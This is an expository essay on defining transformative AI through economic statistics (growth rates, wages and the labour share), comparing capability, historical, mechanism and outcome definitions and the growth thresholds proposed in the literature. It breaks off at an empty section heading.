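# Defining transformative AI by its effect on growth rates, wage levels and the labour share

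## Growth, wages and the labour share: the quantities and how they are linked

Transformative AI commonly means AI that would change the economy about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. One way to make the term precise is to define it by economic statistics rather than by what the machines can do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models of the subject, describes AI as potentially transformative because it may break one or both of two long-standing regularities, a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labour share (the fraction of output that goes to workers).

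Defining transformative AI by its economic effects requires a variable that has long been stable and a criterion for how large and lasting a break in it must be to count as transformative. The usual candidates are growth, wages and the labour share. Simple arithmetic links the three, and a standard theory explains why they have been stable.

### Output, capital and pay

Output is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), and they make comparisons over time with real GDP, which strips out changes in the general price level. Output per person is real GDP divided by population, and its growth rate is the percentage change from one year to the next. Small growth rates compound into large increases over time. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) reports that US output per person, growing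 at about 2 percent a year, rose nearly 17-fold after inflation, from around 3,000 dollars in 1870 to more than 50,000 in 2014.

The capital stock consists of durable things made for use in production, such as machinery, buildings and software. It equals total past investment minus wear and obsolescence. In the United States it is worth about three years of output. It includes computer chips, data centres and robots, so economists often model progress in AI as an increase in the amount of capital or in what capital can do.

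The wage here means average real pay per worker, including benefits such as employer pension contributions. In *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labour share by dividing workers' compensation in a period by output in the same period. Every sale is somebody's income, so the rest goes to the owners of capital, once statisticians have decided how to split items such as self-employment income between labour and capital. The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* puts the US labour share for the second quarter of 2026 at 50.4 or 53 percent, depending on the definition.

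### What each input earns

A production function gives the output an economy can get from any combination of inputs. With only two inputs, capital K and labour L, economists write it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output. They usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the workers with twice the machines produce twice as much. Adding more of only one input raises output by less each time, because extra machines, for example, leave fewer workers to run each one.

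An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market each unit earns its marginal product. Suppose an economy's 100 workers produce goods worth 10 million dollars a year, and adding or removing one worker changes output by 60,000 dollars. A firm that pays 50,000 will lose its staff to a rival that can offer 55,000 and still profit. A firm that pays 70,000 loses money on the last worker and lets that worker go. The wage settles at 60,000 dollars, so the workers together earn 6 million and the labour share is 60 percent. Under constant returns to scale, the same competition over machines gives their owners exactly the remaining 4 million.

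Real markets are not perfectly competitive. In the model Karabarbounis (2023) uses in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, firms can charge more than their costs or pay workers less than their marginal product, and either kind of market power lowers the labour share even when technology doesn't change. A fall in the share is therefore weak evidence about the effect of machines unless we know something about its cause.

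### How easily machines replace workers

The effect of abundant capital on pay depends on how well capital can substitute for labour. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with ordinary goods. When food was much scarcer, people could not replace it with extra clothing, so its price was high and it took a large share of their incomes. As food became plentiful, its price fell so far that its share of spending shrank. Factory-made goods, by contrast, are close substitutes for handmade ones, so as they became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution, buyers switched to them and spent a larger share of their incomes on them.

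The elasticity of substitution measures this difference. It is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of one thing, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. It also determines how far the relative price falls when a thing becomes more abundant. If the elasticity is one half, a 1 percent increase in relative quantity lowers the relative price by 2 percent, so the sellers receive a smaller share of spending. If it is 2, the price falls by only half a percent and their share grows. If it is one, the fall in price offsets the increase in quantity and their share stays the same.

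For capital and labour, the usual formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = ((AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here A measures how much each unit of capital can do, and B how much each worker can do. Technology that raises A is called capital-augmenting because it has the same effect as extra machines. Technology that raises B is called labour-augmenting because it has the same effect as extra workers. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is zero, the elasticity is one and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas: Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), with a between zero and one.

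A numerical example shows how much the formula's results depend on the elasticity. Suppose capital and labour each start with half of income, effective labour (BL) stays fixed, and effective capital (AK) grows a hundredfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as high | rises from 50 to 99 percent | 3.9 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | stays at 50 percent | 10 times as high |
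| 2 | 30 times as high | falls from 50 to 9 percent | 5.5 times as high |
| Infinite | 51 times as high | falls from 50 to 1 percent | unchanged |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer input limits output. In the first row, output can never more than double from its starting level, however many machines the economy adds, and nearly all income eventually goes to labour. At one, the exponents in the Cobb–Douglas formula fix the shares permanently. Above one, the inputs are gross substitutes. Production can then continue without labour, capital alone can sustain growth, and the labour share falls toward zero. The last row shows perfect substitutes, where machines can replace workers at a fixed rate without limit and output is AK + BL.

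Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in today's economies below one. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average estimate was 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two questionable choices of method. These estimates describe the capital that economies have had so far, so they cannot show what the elasticity would be for machines able to do a worker's whole job.

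### The wage identity

The labour share is total pay divided by output. Total pay is the average wage times the number of workers. Rearranging gives an identity, which Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, take as their starting point:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

A collapse in the labour share can leave workers richer or poorer, depending on how much output per worker grows. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60 percent, so the average wage is $60,000. If output per worker rises tenfold to $1 million and the labour share falls to 12 percent, the average wage doubles to $120,000. If the share instead falls to 3 percent, the wage halves to $30,000. The wage is unchanged if the share falls to 6 percent, a tenth of its original level.

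Wages can also rise while the labour share falls in a model that includes AI. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above one. Before the rest of the economy adjusts, it lowers the wage only when that elasticity is above about 3, so wages rise and the labour share falls when the elasticity is between these two values.

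The identity is an accounting relation, so it holds whatever the state of competition, but it cannot show what would have happened to wages if the labour share had stayed constant. The US share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. If output per worker is held fixed, that decline cut the average wage by about 14 percent. But automation that lowers the share also tends to raise output. Autor and Kausik estimate that, on balance, the falling labour share accounts for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their estimate depends on the production function they fitted and on the assumption of competitive markets, and they accept that a fall caused by market power would lower wages directly.

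A definition that uses the identity measures average pay, which can rise while most workers' pay falls. The identity also uses output per worker, whereas definitions based on growth mostly use output per person, and the two diverge if many people stop working. Multiplying the labour share by output per person gives labour income per person, which counts those without jobs as earning nothing.

### The two Kaldor facts

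In papers published in 1957 and 1961, the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor set out what he called "stylized facts" about capitalist economies. The 1961 list has six, including a steady rate of profit and a steady ratio of capital to output. Work on transformative AI mostly uses two of them, that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and that the labour share is roughly constant. By the wage identity, these together imply that average pay rises in step with productivity. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) points out that the 1961 paper presents no data and summarises patterns that others had documented for the years before 1950.

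The growth fact has held up well for the United States. Jones puts average growth of output per person at 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. The Great Depression cut output per person by nearly a fifth in four years but had little lasting effect, and by 1939 the economy was passing its previous peak. Growth varies more over shorter periods, averaging 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. Herrendorf and colleagues find that a constant trend describes the US and British data since 1947 reasonably well, although growth in both countries has been slower since the 1970s.

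The labour share has a weaker record of stability. Karabarbounis recalls that Keynes in 1939 called its stability "a bit of a miracle", while Robert Solow replied in 1958 that it "may be an optical illusion". Pooling several measures and methods, Karabarbounis finds a decline of about 7 percentage points in the United States between 1946 and 2022, most of it in recent decades, and a decline of about 6 points for the world since 1980. The share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies. In Britain, one of the exceptions, it dropped in the 1970s and 1980s and later recovered to about two-thirds. A labour-share criterion therefore has to require a fall of well over 7 points, or it would count a decline that began decades before modern AI.

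Constant growth is also recent. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States combined, output per person was about $590 in the year 1 and $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Between 1500 and 1820 it grew by 0.15 percent a year, which doubles output in some 460 years. Growth then averaged 1.24 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006, and the latter rate doubles output in about 36 years. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, therefore put accelerating growth on their own list of facts that a theory should explain. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the labour share in the distant past are difficult and show no clear long-run trend.

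### Why growth and the labour share stayed constant together

The standard explanation combines gross complements with labour-augmenting technology. It rules out capital accumulation as the source of growth. If capital and labour are gross complements, the shortage of workers limits what additional machines can produce, and growth per person fades, as in the first row of the table. If they are gross substitutes, accumulating machines can sustain growth, but the labour share should then have fallen towards zero, and over two centuries it has not. Capital-augmenting technology fails as an explanation for the same reasons, because it is equivalent to having more machines.

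The remaining case is technology that has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose it raises effective labour by 2 percent a year, in a population of constant size that invests a fixed fraction of its output. Capital grows faster when it is scarce relative to output, because investment is then large compared with the existing stock, and more slowly when it is plentiful. If people save enough, capital growth therefore settles at 2 percent as well, and constant returns to scale mean that output also grows at 2 percent. Neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other, so the labour share stays constant and wages rise by 2 percent a year.

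Hirofumi Uzawa proved the converse in 1961. In the version Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) give in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, if a standard two-input model has steady growth of output per worker with constant, nonzero shares, then its technical change along that path must be labour-augmenting or equivalent to labour-augmenting change. However, Casey and Horii (2023) show in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem* that with three or more inputs, steady growth can include capital-augmenting progress, as long as capital has an elasticity of substitution of one with at least one other input.

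It is harder to explain why technological progress has been labour-augmenting. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their review, follow Daron Acemoglu in arguing that labour is the bottleneck because capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, so inventions that relieve this bottleneck tend to be the most profitable. Kaldor, in a passage quoted by Smith (2019), denied that neoclassical theory could plausibly explain any of the facts, since it implies that the rate of profit should fall as capital accumulates. Labour-augmenting progress removes this contradiction by keeping capital from becoming relatively abundant, but this explanation assumes the kind of progress that the facts require.

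If the explanation is right, a lasting break would mean that growth had begun to work differently. While labour remains the bottleneck, better machines bring only a level gain, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate, and they push the labour share up. Growth can move to a much higher rate if effective labour starts to grow much faster, for example because AI speeds up research. Wages then keep pace with output, and the labour share need not change. Growth can also move to a much higher rate if capital substitutes for labour well enough to drive growth on its own, which is what Trammell and Korinek mean by transformative AI in the 2025 revision. The labour share then normally falls towards zero. They describe one exception, in which machines can build more machines without workers but consumer goods still need both capital and labour, with an elasticity of substitution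 of exactly one. Consumption then grows rapidly and the labour share stays constant.

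## Choosing the kind of definition: capability, historical comparison, mechanism or outcome

Transformative AI can be defined by an outcome, such as a lasting break in growth or in the labour share. It can also be defined by what the machines can do (capability), by comparison with an earlier revolution of similar size (historical comparison), or by how machines come to drive growth (mechanism). The same economy can meet one kind of definition but not another, so anyone writing a definition has to choose a kind before choosing any numbers.

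### Capability

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines "perform every economically valuable task better than humans" and would therefore, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. They set this bar somewhat above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, because transformative AI must also be widely applicable in the economy. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes it more narrowly as mastery of all cognitive work that people can do, including tasks that don't exist yet, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying.

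Under a capability definition, evaluators can test a machine before firms adopt it, while governments still have time to prepare. Evaluators also don't have to separate the effects of AI from those of a recession or a war.

The main weakness lies in the words "if implemented". A machine's abilities change nothing in the economy until somebody finds it worth paying for. Trammell and Korinek show this in the 2025 revision of their review, with a model in which robots can do everything that workers do. Firms divide their capital between robots and ordinary equipment, and they build robots only once

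capital per worker > cost of a robot × α/(1 − α)

where α is the exponent on equipment in a Cobb–Douglas production function and the robot replaces one worker. Suppose α is one-third and the economy has $300,000 of capital per worker. A robot is then worth building only if it costs less than $600,000. At any higher price the capability is complete and the economy carries on as before. Growth raises capital per worker, however, so in this model firms eventually automate everything even if robots never become cheaper.

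The word "every" in Growiec and Prettner's condition is also a problem. Trammell and Korinek mention a conjecture that customers may still want a person for childcare, sport or religious services. If people value such work because a human does it, machines may never do it better, and the condition would remain unmet even if machines did nearly everything else.

### Historical comparison

The best-known definition comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition doesn't specify how AI would do this, so a system that only sped up one important science, or made mass surveillance cheap, could qualify without matching people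 at most tasks. This breadth is the best argument for the definition, since it covers changes in power or warfare that might hardly show in GDP.

Karnofsky conceded that the comparison leaves a great deal to judgment and added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
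- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Two of these still rely on the historical comparison. The test based on jobs and wages is a capability test that includes the cost condition Growiec and Prettner leave out.

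However, Karnofsky's test fixes the list of tasks in 2016, while the work people do keeps changing. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts agriculture's share of US employment at 50 percent in 1870 and 1.5 percent in 2005. Machines took over much of the farm work of 1870 while workers moved to other jobs and growth stayed near 2 percent a year. If AI took over the tasks of 2016 as slowly, it might pass Karnofsky's test without breaking either Kaldor fact. Korinek avoids this problem by including future tasks, but nobody can list those tasks in advance, which makes the test harder to run.

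Readers also differ over how large a change the comparison implies. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

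Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that it is still unclear what a "comparable" change would be. They propose three levels, all of which require a practically irreversible change. No group could undo such a change, even with the will, knowledge and resources. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI affects most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a key sign of it is a widespread rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI changes the measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

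"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" calls AI "transformative" if its effects are as broad as those of electricity or the combustion engine. This is a much lower bar than Karnofsky's, which requires a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Electricity and the combustion engine spread through the United States without moving growth per person far from 2 percent a year. AI could therefore have an equally broad effect and leave both Kaldor facts, steady growth per person and a stable labour share, intact.

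Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define each level by the *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain beforehand what a technology will do. That suits forecasting, but it makes the definition hard to refute, because if the change has not come after twenty years, a defender can reply that the potential is still there.

### The Industrial Revolution as a benchmark

A definition that borrows the scale of the Industrial Revolution should at least fit the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry's averages, in percent a year, show how slow it was by modern standards:

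| Period | Output per person | Total output | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1350s to 1400s | 0.76 | −0.30 | −1.06 |
| England, 1650s to 1700 | 0.82 | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Great Britain, 1700 to 1750s | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Great Britain, 1750s to 1800s | 0.44 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| Great Britain, 1800s to 1850s | 0.74 | 2.08 | 1.34 |

Output per person grew more slowly in the early nineteenth century than in the late seventeenth, or in the decades after the Black Death. So any threshold for average growth per person that included the Industrial Revolution would also include those two earlier periods. After the Black Death, England's total output fell, and the survivors were better off because they each had more land and capital.

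The Industrial Revolution was new in that output per person rose while the population grew quickly, and kept rising. Broadberry concludes that it was less about faster growth than about avoiding periods of decline. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, likewise finds a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

A growth test would date Britain's Industrial Revolution differently depending on whether it used total output or output per person. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) fits straight-line trends to the same annual estimates, extended to 1913. It finds that trend growth of output per person rose from 0.27 to 1.03 percent a year in 1822, the first change since 1707. Trend growth of total output rose four decades earlier, in 1781, from 0.60 to 2.04 percent a year.

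Temporary shocks would have hidden the change from anyone living through it. The size and persistence of the shocks in Crafts and Mills's model imply that ten-year average growth per person has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.76-point rise in trend growth. The average would have to cover about 26 years for the rise to be twice the standard deviation. These figures probably exaggerate the noise around 1822, because the model assumes shocks of one typical size from 1270 to 1913, and Broadberry finds that growth became steadier after 1700. But Crafts and Mills had the advantage of hindsight. They chose the break dates by eye, starting from historians' accounts, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. With a more flexible method that needs no break dates, they found no statistically significant differences in trend growth between periods.

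A ten-year test would very likely have missed the Industrial Revolution, unless its threshold was so low that it also produced false alarms. The rise in growth had an enormous effect because it lasted. Output per person takes about 257 years to double at 0.27 percent annual growth, but about 67 years at 1.03 percent.

The benchmark is also ambiguous about size. Trend growth per person nearly quadrupled during the Industrial Revolution. Applying the same multiple to today's 2 percent would give between 7 and 8 percent a year, while adding the same number of percentage points would give less than 3 percent, not far above the 2.4 percent that Britain averaged from 1950 to 1973. A definition that uses this benchmark has to specify whether "comparable" means the multiple, the increase in points or the eventual effect on living standards.

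### From outcome to mechanism in one review

Trammell and Korinek have defined transformative AI by both outcome and mechanism. In October 2023 they called AI transformative in the sense that it may break one or both Kaldor facts, which is a hedged outcome definition. Their September 2025 revision uses a mechanism definition, under which AI is transformative when it makes capital "a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own". They published the review in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

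The new definition requires a particular cause, which is that capital has become a better substitute for labour. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, a Kaldor fact breaks but this requirement is not met. The change also removes an awkward case that the authors pointed out in 2023. If machines become ever more productive while remaining gross complements to workers, the labour share rises towards one. This would be transformative under the old definition, although output would rise only somewhat.

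The new definition also explains why the two breaks usually occur together, since close substitution normally causes both. In principle, this mechanism can be in place before either break appears in the statistics.

A definition based on a mechanism is hard to apply because nobody can observe the mechanism directly. Economists have to infer the elasticity of substitution from prices and quantities, and they cannot directly observe the technology terms in a production function either. Trammell and Korinek note that two versions of a production function can fit the same data and still imply different wages after full automation. Economists could therefore disagree for years about whether the condition held, whereas a published growth rate or labour share gives them a common figure to argue from.

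The new definition can also miss an explosion of growth that comes from research. In a standard model, technology A improves at a rate proportional to

A^(−β) × (number of researchers)^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much additional researchers speed up research. If machines do the research while producing goods still requires workers, the number of machines grows with output, and output grows with A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each advance raises that growth rate, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

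The evidence on this condition is mixed. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one-third for λ/β across the whole economy, which is too low for an explosion. They calculate a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, although both figures ignore contributions from other fields. They also warn that research may need data from real economic activity, which would hold back even a very large number of automated researchers.

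An explosion of this kind would break the growth fact and so meet the 2023 definition. Trammell and Korinek introduce the 2025 definition when discussing how the economy produces goods, and labour would still be essential to producing them. The explosion would therefore meet the 2025 definition only if "drive growth on its own" also covers capital that works through research.

### What an outcome definition has to specify

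Anyone can check an outcome definition against published statistics without knowing how the machines work, which makes it the natural choice for a bet, a law or a retrospective verdict. Its main drawback is delay, because output lags behind events and a lasting break from trend takes years to confirm. The same outcomes can also have causes other than AI, as when English incomes rose after the Black Death. A definition of transformative AI therefore also needs at least enough evidence about the mechanism to rule out other explanations.

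The 2023 wording doesn't say how large a break must be or what form it must take. Growth models with AI produce four main forms:

- The labour share falls to zero, as it does when machines are gross substitutes for workers and keep multiplying. Growth can be fast or slow.
- Growth jumps to a higher but roughly constant rate. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, land always receives 5 percent of income. Full automation then raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold, after which it stays put.
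- Growth accelerates without limit, but output remains finite at every date (a Type I growth explosion). This happens if machines build more machines and their productivity also rises by a constant percentage each year. The growth rate itself then rises by that percentage.
- Output becomes infinite at a definite date in the equations (a Type II growth explosion). Suppose the growth rate is always proportional to output and starts at 2 percent a year. Output doubles in 25 years, doubles again in the next 12.5, and becomes infinite in year 50.

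Growiec and Prettner point out that infinite output is physically impossible, though a strong acceleration is possible. Anyone who uses either kind of explosion in a definition must therefore also specify how closely, and for how long, the economy has to follow the mathematical pattern.

### Where the four kinds disagree

Three hypothetical economies show how much depends on the choice.

| Economy | Capability | Historical comparison | Mechanism | Outcome |
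|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full capability, slow adoption | Met | Not yet met | Depends on the reading | Not met |
| Fast growth, human labour still essential | Not met | Possibly met | Not met | Growth test met, if the growth lasts |
| Collapsing labour share, ordinary growth | Met | A matter of judgment | Half met | Labour-share test met, growth test not |

In the first economy, AI can do every task better than people, but firms use it for only one-twentieth of their work, where it cuts costs by 40 percent. To a first approximation, output rises by 2 percent (one-twentieth of 40), which is a one-time gain in the level of output. The gain may take time to appear. Growiec and Prettner note that adopting a broadly useful technology can require costly reorganisation, during which productivity stagnates or falls. Whether this economy meets a mechanism definition depends on what the production function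 describes. Capital is already a near-perfect substitute for labour if the function covers every method that firms could use, but the two may still be gross complements if it covers only the methods that firms do use.

A recent scenario illustrates the second economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, model three paths to 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so the tasks that people still do, including physical work, limit output, and capital cannot drive growth alone. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects as transformative even though the machines fall far short of doing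 every task. Their projection ends in 2030, so it cannot show whether growth at that rate would last.

The third economy has machines that can do all human work, but production also depends on a natural resource in fixed supply that nothing can replace. Trammell and Korinek explain that such a resource eventually limits output, however many machines there are. If technology lets each unit of the resource produce 2 percent more each year, output can keep growing at 2 percent, while workers become a shrinking share of a workforce that is mostly machines. If the labour share falls from 60 to 20 percent over twenty years of such growth, average pay falls by about half. Capital has become a close substitute for labour, as the 2025 definition requires, but it does not drive growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit will bind in the foreseeable future, because natural resources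 receive less than 5 percent of income and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

An outcome definition can include or exclude the second and third economies depending on whether it requires a break from one of the Kaldor facts or from both. The 2023 wording, "one or both", includes the third economy on its labour share alone and the second on its growth, provided that the growth lasts. If the definition requires both breaks, the third economy fails, and whether the second qualifies depends on how far the labour share has to fall. A drop to 45 percent is much larger than the decline of recent decades but still leaves workers with nearly half of all income.

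## A growth rate that jumps to a much higher level

The simplest break in growth is a growth jump, a lasting move from one roughly constant rate to a much higher one. A definition based on a growth jump must specify which variable has to grow, the baseline, the size of the jump and how long the new rate must last. Existing thresholds differ on these choices, so an economy could easily pass one and fall far short of another.

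### The thresholds in use

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines explosive growth as 30 percent annual growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, so this is a tenfold increase. Each year would bring a decade's worth of economic and technological progress. Bringing electricity to factories and homes in Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken about seven at ten times the speed.

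The threshold matches a forecast that Davidson wanted to test. In a draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, and had estimated about an 80 percent chance of it by 2100. If economists had strong reasons to expect 3 percent growth for the rest of the century, Cotra's forecast had to be wrong. Davidson found no such reasons, and gave AI-driven explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10 percent.

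Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30 percent threshold but change the baseline, requiring world output to be more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. They also require statistics at least as good as those rich countries produce now, including proper treatment of new products.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a much lower threshold, a sustained rise in total factor productivity (TFP) growth to three to five times its historical average. TFP is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. A lower threshold suits a research agenda that covers income distribution, safety risks and the transition to transformative AI, because these would need attention long before output doubled every three years.

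The growth rate needed to meet the lower bar depends on the baseline. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put TFP growth in the US private business sector at 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, so three to five times the average is 3.6 to 6 percent. Output per worker grows faster than TFP because higher output also allows more investment in capital. If labour receives two-thirds of income and capital keeps pace with output, output per worker would grow by 5.4 to 9 percent a year at this threshold.

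| Threshold | Variable | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent world growth, for comparison | World output | 3 percent | 23 years |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, on a US baseline | TFP | 3.6 to 6 percent | 12 to 20 years |
| The same, converted | Output per worker | 5.4 to 9 percent | 8 to 13 years |
| Cotra | World output | 20 to 30 percent | 2.6 to 3.8 years |
| Davidson | World output | 30 percent | 2.6 years |
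| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output, relative to its previous peak | More than 30 percent | Under 2.6 years, if repeated |

Several forecasts of very powerful AI fall between these thresholds. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with 15 percent growth by 2030, is well above the converted range for output per worker but half of Davidson's figure. RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, with a median of about 2.6. Adding the average to ordinary growth of 2 percent gives roughly 6 percent, so a 30 percent threshold would exclude an economy in which machines could do everybody's job.

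The word "tenfold" is also ambiguous, because ten times world growth is 30 percent but ten times US growth per person is only 20 percent. A definition should therefore give the resulting rate as well as the multiple.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report, Korinek first asks "growth in what?", because economists defined GDP from a human point of view. Output includes investment, so if machines mostly build more machines, output can grow very fast for years while people's consumption lags behind. Population growth contributes only about one percentage point, so the choice between total output and output per person matters less for a 30 percent threshold than for one near 5 percent.

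### Growth driven by capital alone

Growth cannot stay anywhere near 30 percent while a slowly growing workforce limits output. Suppose, then, that machines can do all work, including the work of building machines. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output is proportional to capital:

Y = qK

Here q is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. The economy invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by sY − dK, which equals (sq − d)K, and output grows at the same rate:

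growth rate = sq − d

If labour is not a bottleneck, each new machine adds as much output as the last, so growth continues at the same rate even if technology stops improving.

The rate need not be high, however. US capital is worth about three years of output, which makes q about one-third. If the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, the formula gives annual growth of only 3.3 percent. Today's ratio describes capital that works alongside people, so it is a poor guide to what self-sufficient machines could produce. But the calculation shows that full automation alone doesn't guarantee a jump. The machines must also be cheap relative to what they make, or the economy must invest a much larger share of its output.

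Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, works through both routes to the same result. With a quarter of output invested and 5 percent depreciation, growth of 18 percent requires q to be 0.92, nearly three times today's ratio. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached 18 percent in a 2024 paper with q at only 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent, because investment in their model rises to 56 percent of output. Households choose to save that much because capital pays so well. The growth rate in their model is

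(q − impatience − d) / η

where impatience is 4 percent a year and η, which equals 2, measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises over time. With the same choices, 30 percent growth would require q to be 0.74. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a comparison of published estimates, describes Korinek and Suh's result as a roughly tenfold rise in growth, yet it misses even the bottom of Cotra's range.

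Erdil and Besiroglu approach the question through the cost of a machine worker. In their model, with no technological progress at all, growth exceeds 30 percent if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimated the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, the economy has to invest 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Their estimate also leaves out robot bodies. But they expected hardware costs to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold increase in less than a decade.

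### The effect of land

Machines cannot build more land. Trammell and Korinek therefore add a fixed factor that always receives the same share of income. If that share is 5 percent, a 1 percent increase in everything except land raises output by 0.95 percent. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, and human labour has become a negligible part of production, so

growth = technology growth + 0.95 × growth

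and therefore

growth = technology growth / 0.05

The same reasoning applies before automation, except that labour is fixed as well as land. Capital receives about a third of income, so the divisor is about two-thirds. Technology growth of 1 percent a year then gives output growth of 1.5 percent before automation and 20 percent after it.

The difference comes from reinvestment. One percent more output allows 1 percent more capital. Before automation, that capital adds another third of a percent to output, then a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5 percent including the initial 1 percent. After automation, the successive additions are 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and so on, and the total is 20 percent. The result is sensitive to land's share. Growth would be 10 percent a year if land's share were 10 percent, and 33 percent a year if it were 3 percent.

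Without land, steady technological progress would keep raising q and growth would accelerate indefinitely. With a fixed factor that receives a constant share of income, growth instead jumps to a new constant rate. If the fixed factor were irreplaceable, it would eventually cap output.

The multiplier of 20 applies only in the long run, which can be decades away. In the earlier case, with a quarter of output invested, 5 percent depreciation and q at one-third, capital grows at 3.3 percent and output at 4.2 percent just after full automation. Improving technology then raises growth so slowly that it takes about 80 years to reach 10 percent. If q starts at 0.92 instead, growth is about 18 percent from the first year. A forecast of a jump soon after full automation therefore depends on cheap machines or very high investment, because the land-share formula alone does not imply one.

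The example also shows a problem with thresholds for TFP. TFP, which represents technology in this model, grows by 1 percent a year both before and after automation, while output growth rises more than tenfold. Such an economy would reach Cotra's threshold in the long run but not Brynjolfsson and colleagues' much lower one. Automation would probably raise TFP during the transition, as firms replaced expensive workers with cheaper machines. Even so, a definition meant to cover growth driven by capital needs a threshold for output or output per person, either in place of the TFP threshold or as another way to qualify.

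### Weak links and level gains

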